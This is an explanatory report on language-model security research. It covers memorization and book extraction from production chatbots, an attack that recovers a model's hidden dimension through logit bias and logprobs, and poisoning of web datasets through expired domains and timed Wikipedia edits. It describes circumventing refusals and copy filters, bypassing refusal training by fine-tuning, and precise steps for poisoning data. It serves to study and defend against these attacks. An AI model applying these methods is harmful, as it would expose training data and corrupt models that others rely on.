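Many of the matches are common phrases that anyone might write, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" from Llama 3.1 8B. Others are unlikely to be coincidences, like a fragment about the frequency of microwaves that appears on only a handful of web pages. A figure like 15% counts both kinds, so it overstates how much rare text the models had memorized.

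Two comparisons suggest that memorization still accounts for part of the overlap. When models wrote news articles about events from before their training ended, the matching share was almost twice as high as for later events. The researchers also compared the models' writing with stories, explanations and film reviews that people had written online. At least half of the human texts of each kind contained no match, while the median share for the models was as high as 7.5%.

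Film reviews written by people had a high average overlap with web text, over 7%, mainly because some reviewers had plagiarized. Of 135 reviews with at least 80% overlap, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied reviews from elsewhere.

Long copied passages are better evidence of memorization, and they were much rarer. About 2.5% of the models' answers contained a match of at least 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of at least 1,000. Claude 3 Opus copied 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes. Claude 3 Haiku copied 1,024 characters of code into a tutorial on setting up a web server. OpenAI's claim is fairly accurate for long passages, if "rare" means one answer in 10,000. But at that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 100 such answers, and the users would have no reason to suspect that the text was copied.

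On average, instructing a model not to reproduce existing text reduced the share of matching text from about 16% to about 6% for the Llama 3.1 models, and by at least three percentage points for the GPT and Claude models. Even with this instruction, models occasionally copied strings of 600 to 700 characters.

### Books from four production models

In January 2026, researchers at Stanford and Yale reported much longer copying in *Extracting books from production language models*. One of them, A. Feder Cooper, had also worked on the ChatGPT papers. The team tried to extract 13 books from four production models between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model only a few words from the start of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied, but the researchers had to circumvent the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

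The researchers counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the same order as in the book. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter book. The costs cover only the repeated requests to continue.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost | Complied without circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | no |
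| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | yes |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | yes |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | no |

Even GPT-4.1's 4% amounts to about 3,200 words. The longest passage extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was just over 4,000 characters, probably about 700 words.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Of these four books, the Harry Potter book and *1984* are still under copyright in the United States. The copies were not always clean; the output for *The Great Gatsby*, for instance, repeated long stretches of the novel.

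As a check, the researchers tested the models on a novel published on July 31, 2025, well after all four models' training data ended. None of them could continue even its opening, which supports the view that the long matches came from memory. The researchers also excluded text that merely resembled a book. For example, GPT-4.1 wrote a scene with the characters and plot of *A Game of Thrones*, but it contained no passage close enough to the original to count.

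The Harry Potter result is far from typical. Most of the researchers' attempts recovered 10% or less, even though they had mostly chosen books that Llama 3.1 70B was known to have memorized heavily. For one of the 13 books, *The Duchess War*, no model got past the first step. A low percentage can still mean a lot of copying. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 produced is about 3,700 words.

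The table also doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorized. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers adjusted the settings for each model to recover as much text as they could, partly by avoiding filters that block copied text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. A more persistent method that restarted at each chapter recovered more of its memorized text, so its 4% partly reflects its refusals.

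## What OpenAI and Google changed in their APIs and chat models, and why

The attack on the last layer needed two API features, logit bias to push a hidden token into the list of top tokens and logprobs to reveal its score. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in early 2024 to weaken this combination. The problem exposed by the ChatGPT attack was harder for OpenAI to fix, because blocking the prompt would not remove the large amounts of text the model had memorized.

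### Possible defenses and their costs

Carlini and colleagues list eight ways to prevent the attack on the last layer or make it more expensive.

| Defense | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Prevents it | Customers lose control over word choice |
| Offer a list of banned tokens instead | Prevents the reference-token method | Customers can ban words but not favor them |
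| Forbid logit bias and logprobs in one query | Makes it about 10 times as expensive | Customers can't get the scores of tokens they choose |
| Add noise to the logits | Prevents it if the noise is strong enough | Less accurate output |
| Limit biased queries per prompt | Leaves the attacker with too few logits | The company must track every customer's queries |
| Look for suspicious traffic | May catch an attacker | Attackers can often evade detection |
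| Add a nonlinear step before the logits | Removes the pattern the attack relies on | A much larger last layer |
| Add fake dimensions to the last layer | Makes the model look wider than it is | Slight noise in every output |

Some customers use logit bias to keep a model's answers within a fixed set of options, and others use it to shift the model's word choice to imitate fine-tuning. OpenAI's help page on the feature gives the example of a recipe generator. The developer can ban "pot" for cooks who don't own one, or add 5 to the logit of "microwave" to get more microwave recipes. A list of banned tokens would support only the ban on "pot".

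Carlini and colleagues write that such a list would still prevent their attack. That seems too strong if the API also returns logprobs calculated after the ban. In the earlier example, the model gave "Paris" a logprob of −0.0659. Banning "Lyon" raises it to −0.0181, because "Paris" takes over most of the probability that "Lyon" had. If $y$ is the logprob before the ban and $y'$ the logprob after it, the probability of "Lyon" was

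$$p = 1 - e^{\,y-y'} \approx 0.047$$

which is correct. This is their own one-logprob attack with a complete ban in place of a bias of −1, and it has the same weakness with very unlikely tokens. A company that switched to a list of banned tokens would therefore be safer if it calculated the logprobs before applying the ban.

Limiting biased queries per prompt works because the attacker needs more than $h$ logits for each prompt, where $h$ is the model's hidden dimension. At five logprobs per query, 800 queries would yield at most 4,000 logits, too few to measure a hidden dimension of 4,096. But a limit chosen to fit one model would give attackers a clue to that model's size. An attacker could also spread the queries over many accounts, so the company would have to count uses of each prompt across all customers. Carlini and colleagues warn that this creates a privacy risk, because a customer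 who hit the limit on the first try would learn that someone else had been sending the same prompt.

The nonlinear step would require much more memory and computation. In the proposed design, the model expands the hidden vector until it has more entries than the vocabulary, applies a nonlinear function, and then multiplies by a second matrix. With LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that matrix alone would have more than a billion entries, about eight times as many as the whole last layer of LLaMA 7B.

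Adding fake dimensions is much cheaper and works on a finished model. The company appends random numbers to each hidden vector and adds columns to $W$ that are large enough to look like real dimensions but too small to noticeably change the text. Carlini and colleagues used this to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden dimension of 1,024 instead of 768.

### What changed in March 2024

Carlini and colleagues first thought of their attack in 2020, but they saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realized it would work on the APIs for models like ChatGPT. They had a working version in November and notified the companies in December. Google changed its API first, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024, according to the timeline published with the paper. Anthropic had nothing to fix because it had never offered logit bias.

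*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) describes both companies' fix as limiting customers' ability to use logit bias and logprobs in the same query, and gives no further details of what Google did. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), its public list of API updates, has no entry between February 9 and March 14, 2024, but some customers reported the change after their programs stopped working.

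One user wrote in *Logit_bias does not work now*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, that code from a month earlier no longer had the same effect. After some testing, the user concluded that OpenAI had changed the logprobs on March 3. A logit bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the logprobs the API returned.

Before the change, adding 4 to the logit of "Lyon" in the "Paris" example made the API report logprobs of −0.32 for "Lyon" and −1.32 for "Paris". After the change, the model would still usually write "Lyon", but the API would report the original values, −3.07 and −0.07. The attacker would lose little if the vocabulary had only three tokens, but in a vocabulary of 100,000, nearly all tokens rank too low to appear in the returned list, and the bias can no longer bring them into it.

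In a second thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, a user reported the same change as of March 4 and noted that the API now returned up to 20 logprobs instead of five. Twenty is still too few for the attack, which needs at least 1,024 logits per prompt even for ada.

The fix also affected customers who were not trying to steal a model. Suppose a developer has a model answer multiple-choice questions and wants the probability it assigns to each option from A to E. Before March 2024, the developer could add 100 to the logits of those five letters, and the API would return exactly those five logprobs. After the change, the API might return logprobs for "B" and for other possible first words, such as "The" and "Option", but not for the other letters. When a developer asked for something similar in *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, another user replied that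 this was the "attack" OpenAI had disabled.

OpenAI had restricted a similar combination in 2023. Its API had an option called echo, which returned the prompt along with the reply. When customers combined it with logprobs, they got scores for every position in the prompt, so one long prompt could replace many short ones. OpenAI stopped customers from combining the two options but still allowed each on its own. Carlini and colleagues cite this as a precedent for their proposed restriction, but they don't explain why OpenAI made the change.

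Whatever the reason, the 2023 restriction made it harder for outsiders to study memorization. With both options, a tester could send a passage from a book in a single request and see the probability the model assigned to each successive token. Hayes and colleagues used the same kind of measurement on open models.

### What an attacker can still do

The fix made the attack more expensive but didn't rule it out. An attacker without logprobs can still recover the logits by observing how logit bias changes which tokens the model picks. Carlini and colleagues estimate that having both logit bias and logprobs made their attack 10 times cheaper. At 10 times the original estimate, recovering the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct would cost about $20,000 and finding its hidden dimension about $2,000, and a competitor could easily afford either.

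OpenAI has since gone further with at least one model. When it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it told developers that the model did not support logprobs or custom temperature settings. The lack of a temperature setting should also hinder the attack that works without logprobs, because its simplest version requires a temperature of 0. OpenAI did not address logprobs when it announced GPT-6.2 that November.

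Support for logprobs varies among other models. In September 2026, OpenAI still listed them as an optional output of its Responses API. A user in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?* got 20 logprobs from gpt-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025. Another user reported in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* that requests for logprobs had suddenly begun to fail on GPT-5.2 but still worked on GPT-5.1. A temporary fault may have caused these failures.

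It is also unclear whether logit bias still works. OpenAI's help page still explained the feature in July 2026, but a user in the thread about specific tokens found that it no longer affected the output of any model they tried. If the same was true of every model, the remaining attack would fail too, because it depends on the bias changing which token the model outputs.

OpenAI did not explain why GPT-6 Astra lacks logprobs, and the 2024 attack is only one possible reason. OpenAI may also have wanted to keep competitors from using logprobs to distill the model, or it may not have wanted to support an old feature on a new kind of model.

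There is less evidence about Google's current models. A user in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* reported that Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected a request for logprobs. The user had sent the request through an interface that lets programs written for OpenAI's API use Gemini, and the error message suggested that this interface did not recognize the logprobs setting. The report is therefore weak evidence about Google's own API and about how Google had changed PaLM-2 a year or more earlier.

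### Hiding the hidden dimension

In 2026, Boyle and colleagues proposed adding noise to a model's logits to conceal its hidden dimension, even from an attacker who could see every logit. The noise has to meet several conditions.

If the model adds new random noise to each reply, an attacker can send the same prompt many times and average the results. In tests, this began to work after about 40 repetitions. Fake dimensions have the same weakness if the model draws new random numbers for every query. Adding the same noise to every output doesn't help, because it barely changes how many dimensions the outputs occupy.

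The noise therefore has to differ between prompts but stay the same whenever someone repeats a prompt. Boyle and colleagues generate it from the model's last hidden vector and a secret key. They use the hidden vector rather than the last few words of the prompt because an attacker could end every prompt with the same words and always get the same noise.

Noise can also change which token ranks first, which makes the model's answers worse. To reduce this risk, the researchers first multiply all the logits by a random number between 1 and 4 and apply the function

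$$\text{softplus}(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$$

Softplus alone would not protect the model, because an attacker could reverse it. The researchers then add Gaussian noise to a quarter of the logits. Softplus barely changes large positive logits, so the multiplication widens the gaps between them and makes the noise less likely to change their order.

They tested several versions on Mistral-7B. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the share of the next-token probability that moved to different tokens.

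| Version | MMLU accuracy | Probability moved | Hides the dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.78% | 0% | no |
| Noise on a quarter of the logits | 55.28% | 14% | yes |
| Noise on half of the logits | 53.65% | 23% | yes |
| Softplus only | 57.78% | 48% | no |
| Softplus and noise on a quarter of the logits | 56.55% | 50% | yes |

The combined method lowered accuracy by 1.23 percentage points, about half as much as the best version with noise alone. The researchers also found no loss of fluency in the generated text.

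The last two rows show a drawback that these tests largely miss. Softplus turns all strongly negative logits into numbers close to zero. Logits of −5 and −10, for example, become 0.007 and 0.00005, so two tokens that differed in probability by a factor of about 150 become almost equally likely. The thousands of unlikely tokens in a language model's vocabulary together gain a lot of probability. This matters little when the model always or nearly always picks its top token, as in the fluency test, which used a temperature of 0.1. A customer who samples at an ordinary temperature would probably notice a much bigger difference, and one who uses logprobs to judge the model's confidence would get misleading numbers.

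The method's security is also provisional. The researchers broke two of their own versions that used constant offsets instead of bell-curve noise. In one of these, they estimated the dimension as 3,600, when it was actually 4,096. The version with bell-curve noise withstood every attack they tried, but they call for more work on such attacks.

### What OpenAI could do about ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues reported the ChatGPT flaw to OpenAI 50 days after finding it. By then, other people had already posted the repeated-word prompt online, but they hadn't recognized the training text in its output. The 90-day disclosure period therefore still kept the more important finding, that the prompt could extract training data, from becoming public. When the researchers published in November 2023, they wrote that they believed it was now safe to share. Their disclosure statement does not describe any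 change by OpenAI.

OpenAI could easily stop ChatGPT from answering requests to repeat a word forever. This would block the known attack but leave the memorized text in the model, where another prompt might extract it. Nasr and colleagues note that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests related to extracting training data. In the revised version of their study, they bypassed this training with cheap fine-tuning.

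OpenAI kept expanding its fine-tuning service, and its changelog lists new options for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o in the summer of 2024 and for GPT-4.1 in April 2025. The researchers had needed special access to fine-tune GPT-4, but ordinary customers could fine-tune these later models. The only OpenAI models the study tested were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it doesn't show whether the newer ones leak training text after fine-tuning. OpenAI may have added safeguards that the changelog doesn't list.

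A company can also check a model's replies and block any that copy training text. OpenAI is in a better position to do this than the researchers were, because it could use the same kind of index to search the actual training set instead of a substitute. The team that extracted books from production models in 2025 adjusted its settings partly to avoid filters on copied text, so at least some companies were using such filters by then.

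Exact-match filters are easy to evade. In the *Great Gatsby* example from Cooper and colleagues, such a filter would miss about 60% of LLaMA 13B's copies because they differ slightly from the original. A looser filter would catch more of them but also block more legitimate text, such as common phrases and short quotations. Filters can also leak information, because if a chatbot always stops in the middle of a memorized passage, an attacker can use where it stops to test whether a particular document was in the training set.

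Removing the text from the model itself is much harder. Models are more likely to memorize text that they see many times, so a developer can delete duplicates from the training set. But this did not reduce extraction in the clearest comparison that Nasr and colleagues made. They attacked two sizes of Pythia, each with one version trained on the original dataset and another trained on the dataset without duplicates, and counted the unique memorized sequences in a billion tokens of output.

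| Model | Original dataset | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 811,384 | 837,582 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,281,172 | 1,313,758 |

In both cases, the model trained without duplicates produced 2–4% more memorized sequences. This may be because removing duplicates shrinks the dataset, so a model trained for just as long sees the remaining text more often. Deduplication could still protect passages that had many copies, even if the model memorized others in their place.

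In 2025, production models released well after the ChatGPT attack could still reproduce long passages from books, so the industry had not solved memorization. Developers of open models have even fewer options. Nasr and colleagues also notified the developers of LLaMA, Mistral, Falcon and OPT, who could improve their next models but could not add a filter to copies people had already downloaded.

### Why the companies acted

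Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack, and they worked with both companies to put defenses in place before publishing. Some OpenAI customers also attributed the changes to the attack. In the thread *Logit_bias not working as expected*, one user named the paper and wrote that OpenAI had "turned off the stealing", but the user was relying on the paper, so this is not independent confirmation. The researchers document the cause of the changes well, but the companies' own reasons mostly have to be inferred.

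The publication deadline seems to have done more than the initial warning to prompt a fix. The researchers say that Google acted after the usual 90 days and that OpenAI followed on March 3. If the full 90 days had passed by then, they must have notified both companies by about December 4, 2023. On December 15, apparently after the warning, OpenAI added logprobs, one of the two features used in the attack, to the API for its chat models. It then seems to have restricted the combined use of the two features when the deadline arrived. The researchers' timeline may be approximate, however, and the team that added logprobs may not have known about the attack.

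OpenAI also wanted to protect its own secrets, as shown by its request that the researchers not publish the hidden dimensions of its GPT-3.5 models. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues had notified the services affected by their attack but reported no changes to any API. That attack threatened models that customers had trained on those services, so customers would have borne most of the loss. In 2024 the companies' own models were at risk, and these were far more valuable.

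Self-interest can't fully explain why the outcomes for ChatGPT and the API differed, though, because training data is also a company secret. Nasr and colleagues presume that companies keep their training sets private to hide how they collect data and to protect private or licensed material. The ChatGPT attack exposed some of ChatGPT's training data, along with the personal details of people who had no control over the model.

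Having coauthors at Google DeepMind and OpenAI may have helped the researchers reach the right people. But they write that the five OpenAI models were the only production models they could get advance permission for. As a result, the model-stealing paper has no measurements for Google's PaLM-2, even though most of its authors worked for Google. The researchers have published no evidence that the coauthors influenced either company's decision to change its API.

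The companies had another reason to act: a second group had found the attack independently, so keeping it secret would not protect them for long. Finlayson and colleagues were running much the same attack on OpenAI's API in February 2024, weeks before the change. Carlini and colleagues cite that work as evidence that malicious actors could find the flaw too. It's unclear whether either company knew about Finlayson's group when it decided on a fix.

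Copyright lawsuits may have given developers a reason to add filters for copied text, since a chatbot that reproduces a newspaper article gives the newspaper evidence to use in court. The lawsuits are a much less likely reason for the March 2024 change to logprobs, which did nothing to stop a model from reproducing text. They could more plausibly explain the 2023 restriction on echo, which removed a way to measure how well a model had memorized a copyrighted passage, but that is speculation.

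The difficulty of a fix probably explains the most about how the companies responded. OpenAI controlled both its API and ChatGPT, but ChatGPT was much harder to fix. Returning logprobs without the bias was a small change that inconvenienced few developers. Removing memorized text could mean retraining a model, with no guarantee that the new one would memorize less. The available remedies for ChatGPT were therefore simpler measures, such as refusals and filters, that made the text harder to extract.

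## Poisoning web datasets through expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

An attacker can poison a dataset without access to any model by changing web content that developers later download and train on. Getting that content into a dataset is the hard part, and most earlier studies assumed that attackers could do it.

Researchers had already planted errors in models by altering as little as 0.001% of their training data. But the web is so large that someone who puts up a new page can't tell whether a future dataset will include it. In their poisoning paper, Carlini and colleagues therefore targeted pages that a dataset was certain to include. In split-view poisoning, the attacker takes over a web address that a published dataset already lists, so people who download the data later receive different content from what the maintainer saw. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a page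 shortly before a scheduled snapshot saves it.

The threat model for both attacks is an attacker with little money or skill and no inside help, who knows only public information such as a dataset's list of web addresses or a snapshot schedule. It also assumes honest maintainers and download tools that have not been tampered with.

### Why image datasets are lists of addresses

LAION, a nonprofit, publishes some of the largest image datasets as lists of links to pictures. According to LAION's *Questions, answered*, the organization downloaded the pictures to measure how well each one matched its caption, then discarded them. The captions come from the descriptions that websites attach to their images. LAION suggests a tool called img2dataset for downloading the pictures again.

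Publishing only a list of links simplifies LAION's legal position. LAION argues that European and German copyright exceptions for research allow it to publish the links. It tells people who want a picture taken down to contact the website that hosts the picture.

Some of the links are already old when a dataset is released. According to LAION, the images in LAION-400M, released in 2021, came from pages crawled between 2014 and 2021. LAION kept only pairs whose image and caption matched well enough, but it checked the image the website was serving at the time. If the site later serves a different image, the dataset's list of links stays the same, and a downloader can't detect the swap without a fingerprint of the original file.

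### How an attacker takes over an address

The simplest way to control an old address is to buy its domain. People lease domain names, and a name becomes available again if the holder stops paying. The rules are in *Part V* of a guide from ICANN, the organization that coordinates domain names. A registrar, the company that manages the lease, may give the holder between 1 and 45 days after expiry to renew. Once the registrar deletes the name, the holder has 30 more days to restore it. After that, anyone can register it.

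Suppose the owner of the gardening site with the red tulips lets the domain expire on March 1. If the registrar allows the full 45 days, it deletes the name on April 15, and the owner can recover it until May 15. An attacker can then buy the domain and serve any other picture at the tulip photograph's URL. Everyone who downloads the dataset from then on gets the new picture. The attacker doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, as long as they keep paying for the domain.

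The attacker can't add rows to the maintainer's list or change the captions in it. But the captions are public, so the attacker can read them before buying any domains. To change what a model learns about tulips, for example, the attacker can look for expired domains whose images have captions mentioning tulips. An attacker who just wants to control as many images as possible can rank the domains by images per dollar.

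Criminals already buy expired domains to spread malware or steal data. They have taken over domains that once belonged to defunct banks, and domains that hosted code libraries other websites still load.

### How much of each dataset was for sale

Carlini and colleagues used two data centers to look up every domain in ten datasets, once in May and once in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. ICANN's *Expired Registration Recovery Policy* requires the registry to disable a deleted name during the 30 days in which its holder can still restore it, so a name can look expired before anyone can buy it. The researchers therefore also checked whether a registrar was offering each name. They excluded names that belonged to squatters, because buying from them is often slow and expensive.

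The table gives the results, including those for three datasets that came out after the first version of the paper. The last two columns show minimum values.

| Dataset | Released | Size (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% | not measured |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% | not measured |
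| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% | not measured |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 33 |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
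| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 15 |

Older datasets generally had more images on expired domains because their domains had had more time to lapse, but new datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M was released on August 30, 2022, during the study, and that same day an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it, and some of the domains they collected first had already expired.

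FaceScrub, a dataset of celebrity faces, has the largest share of images on domains that can be bought, at 0.61%, but that is only about 650 images. In LAION-400M, the share is 0.05%, or about 200,000 images.

An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000 images) for no more than $60 a year. Spending more brings diminishing returns, because the attacker buys the domains with the most images per dollar first. For LAION-400M, $1,000 would have bought 0.05% and $10,000 only 0.06%, though the researchers collected those two sets of prices about a year apart.

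The paper also states that $60 would have bought at least 0.01% of every dataset. This is hard to reconcile with its figure for LAION-2B-en, of which $1,000 bought only about 0.01%. The abstract makes the $60 claim only for LAION-400M and COYO-700M.

Reviewers for the 2024 security conference that accepted the paper complained that the attack revealed no new kind of flaw, since it worked only where standard integrity checks were missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such checks. The three datasets from 2023 support their reply, because they were released after the attack was public and still lacked image fingerprints.

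### Who was still downloading the images

Buying expired domains would achieve little if nobody still downloaded the datasets. To find out whether anyone did, the researchers bought six domains from each of the ten original datasets. Three were the available domains that hosted the most images, and the other three were chosen at random. Carlini says in the talk *Practical poisoning of machine learning models* that these purchases gave the researchers control of 0.01% of each dataset.

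Starting in August 2022, their server recorded each request's time, the image it asked for, and a scrambled version of the sender's IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet. The server received about 15 million requests a month, or six per second. Many came from search engines and other visitors with no interest in the datasets, so the researchers counted a download only if an IP address met two conditions:

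- It requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on the researchers' domains, including at least one image from each of the six domains.
- At least half of its requests to the researchers' domains were for images in that dataset.

For CC-3M, the server received 51,000 image requests a month from 2,401 IP addresses. Of these addresses, 70 met the first condition, 2,007 met the second, and 64 met both. Those 64 sent 28,000 of the requests.

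The order of the requests is further evidence that these were real downloads. The datasets list their images in random order, yet most computers downloading Conceptual 12M requested its images in exactly the listed order. Some finished in a few hours and others took several weeks. About 77% of all traffic to the domains also had a user agent for Firefox 72, an outdated browser version that the developers of img2dataset had written into the tool's code.

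In six months, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. This roughly matches the table, where the minimum rates add up to 115 a month, or 690 in six months. The later version of the paper gives the study's length as twelve months but still reports the 800 downloads as a six-month total.

The true number was probably higher, because the filter missed anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses or downloaded only part of a dataset. Partial downloads were common for the largest collections, which people often used as a source for smaller ones. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of images from LAION-2B-en. But the logs don't show how many downloaders later trained a model.

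The researchers' server answered every image request with a "not found" error, and they had checked that standard download tools would skip the image. Downloaders lost nothing, because the domains had stopped working before the study.

Each domain's home page explained the research and offered to return the domain to its previous owner, but nobody wrote to the researchers. ETH Zurich's ethics board ruled the study exempt, and Google, which has no such board, had internal experts review the plan.

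### The search for real attacks

Anyone could have bought these domains years earlier, so Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack. They searched for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now served different images.

The researchers began with CC-3M because they had its original images. Among domains hosting more than ten images, one had a new owner and visibly different pictures, but the new owner was a squatter who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter test that flagged any change to an image file found two more candidates. In both cases, the original owner had briefly let the registration lapse and later saved the images in a new format.

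LAION-400M was harder to search because so many of its images had changed. By August 2022, about 183 million of its 408 million images, spread over 4.2 million of its 5.6 million domains, differed noticeably from the originals. The researchers inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. Some were for sale and others no longer hosted the images, but none looked malicious.

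This makes a large, careless attack on either dataset unlikely. The search could still have missed a small attack, because the researchers inspected only about one in a thousand of the changed LAION-400M domains, and their CC-3M search skipped domains with ten or fewer images. They also didn't search the other eight datasets.

### A simulated attack on an image model

Carlini and Andreas Terzis had previously poisoned models trained on three million captioned images, but in that study the attacker could also write the captions. LAION-400M is more than 100 times larger, and its captions are fixed. To test whether poisoning would still work, Carlini and colleagues altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it.

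The model was an open version of CLIP, which learns to match images with text. It turns each image and caption into a vector, and training brings the vectors of each matching pair closer together. To classify a photo, the model compares the photo's vector with those of possible labels, such as "apple" and "bicycle", and chooses the closest.

To make the model call an unrelated photo an apple, the researchers chose 1,000 images that were hosted on domains for sale and had captions containing the word "apple". They replaced each one with the unrelated photo. The model was then trained repeatedly on that photo paired with captions about apples, which pulled the photo's vector toward the word. The researchers did the same for nine other labels, each with its own photo.

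The researchers chose another ten harmless photos and tried to make a safety filter reject them. The filter came with the image generator Stable Diffusion and used CLIP vectors to block pictures that were too close to a list of sexual or otherwise unsafe concepts. The researchers substituted each photo for 1,000 images that LAION had labeled unsafe. For each of the two goals, buying all the necessary domains would have cost at most $1,000.

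Training such a model is expensive, so the researchers tested all 20 attacks on one model. Each attack changed 0.00025% of the dataset, and all 20 together changed about 0.005%. The model gave the wrong label to 60% of the photos in the first group. In the second group, the success rate was above 90% according to the main text and exactly 90% according to the appendix.

With ten photos per goal, those rates mean six successes for the first goal and nine or ten for the second. The test shows the attack can work without control of the captions, but it is too small to measure the success rate precisely. The researchers also trained the model themselves, so the second result applies to a filter built on a poisoned model, not to the filter already in use.

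Ordinary data cleaning might also have stopped these attacks. A developer who removed duplicate images after downloading would probably delete most of the 1,000 copies of a photo. Repeating LAION's check that images match their captions could catch the apple attack, because the photo had nothing to do with apples. The researchers tested neither step. An attacker could try to get past these checks by varying the photo or choosing one that looked a little more like an apple.

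### Why Wikipedia's snapshots were predictable

An attacker can't buy a Wikipedia article, and when editors revert an edit, they do so within five minutes about half the time. But developers normally train on the regular snapshots Wikipedia offers, because it forbids crawlers from copying the live site. If an article contains a false sentence when the snapshot saves it, the sentence stays in that snapshot even if an editor removes it from the live site a minute later.

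Many training sets rely on these snapshots. English Wikipedia supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile. Some smaller datasets consist entirely of Wikipedia text.

When Carlini and colleagues studied the process in 2022, Wikipedia saved its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs worked in parallel, each saving its own block of articles in order of ID number. The job took nearly a day, so an attacker who knew only the starting time could mistime an edit by many hours.

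Each program worked at nearly the same speed every time, however, so it reached a given article after about the same delay in every snapshot. If $t_0$ is the time the new snapshot starts, $t_{0,\text{prev}}$ the time the previous one started, and $t_{i,\text{prev}}$ the time it saved article $i$, then the new snapshot will save that article at about

$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

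Wikipedia publishes the starting times of its snapshots. Suppose the previous snapshot started at midnight and saved an article at 14:25. If the next one starts at 02:00, it should reach the article 14 hours and 25 minutes later, at 16:25.

Wikipedia doesn't publish the time at which each article was saved, but the attacker can work it out from the public record of edits. Suppose the snapshot includes an edit made at 14:10 to an article slightly earlier in the same block. The program must have saved that article, and every later one in the block, after 14:10. If the snapshot is missing an edit made at 14:40 to a slightly later article, the program had already saved that article by 14:40. It must therefore have saved the articles separating these two between 14:10 and 14:40. The researchers drew a straight line through many such intervals to estimate the time for each article.

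These estimates were off by at most 27 minutes on average. Most predictions for the next snapshot were within 30 minutes of the times the researchers later worked out for it. The paper's measurements don't support its remark that an attacker can predict the time "down to the minute". Snapshots also got slightly faster over time, so the formula tended to predict times that were slightly too late.

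### Editing too early or too late

An attacker who edits an article after the program has passed it misses the snapshot, but the earlier the edit, the more time someone has to undo it. To measure that risk, the researchers collected all edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 and identified reversions by words such as "revert" in the editor's comment. About 35% of the reversions came more than 30 minutes after the preceding edit, and about 32% came more than an hour after.

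Carlini and colleagues then looked for the best time to edit. The attacker makes each edit at the predicted time $\hat t_i$ plus an adjustment $a$, which is negative if the attacker wants to be early. The researchers didn't know exactly when the snapshot saved each article, only that it was between $t_i^{\text{low}}$ and $t_i^{\text{high}}$. For a set of articles $D$, they calculated the share of edits that would end up in the snapshot as at least

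$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\bigl(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i + a;\, t_i^{\text{high}})\bigr)\bigl(1 - \mathbb{1}[\hat t_i + a > t_i^{\text{low}}]\bigr)$$

The first bracket is the chance that nobody undoes the edit before the latest possible save time. The second is 1 if the attacker edits before the earliest possible save time and 0 otherwise. For an article that the snapshot saved between 16:10 and 16:40, an edit at 16:00 counts as a success only if it would have lasted until 16:40. An edit at 16:20 counts as a failure, even though the program may not have saved the article until 16:30.

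The best value of $a$ gave 6.5%, so if an attacker had edited every English Wikipedia article once, at least 6.5% of the edits should have entered the snapshot.

That figure is surprisingly low given the study's data on reversions. The researchers write elsewhere that editors revert 90% of malicious edits within a day, so an attacker who made every edit a full day early should get about 10% of them into the snapshot without precise timing. The researchers don't explain the difference. They may have tried only small values of $a$.

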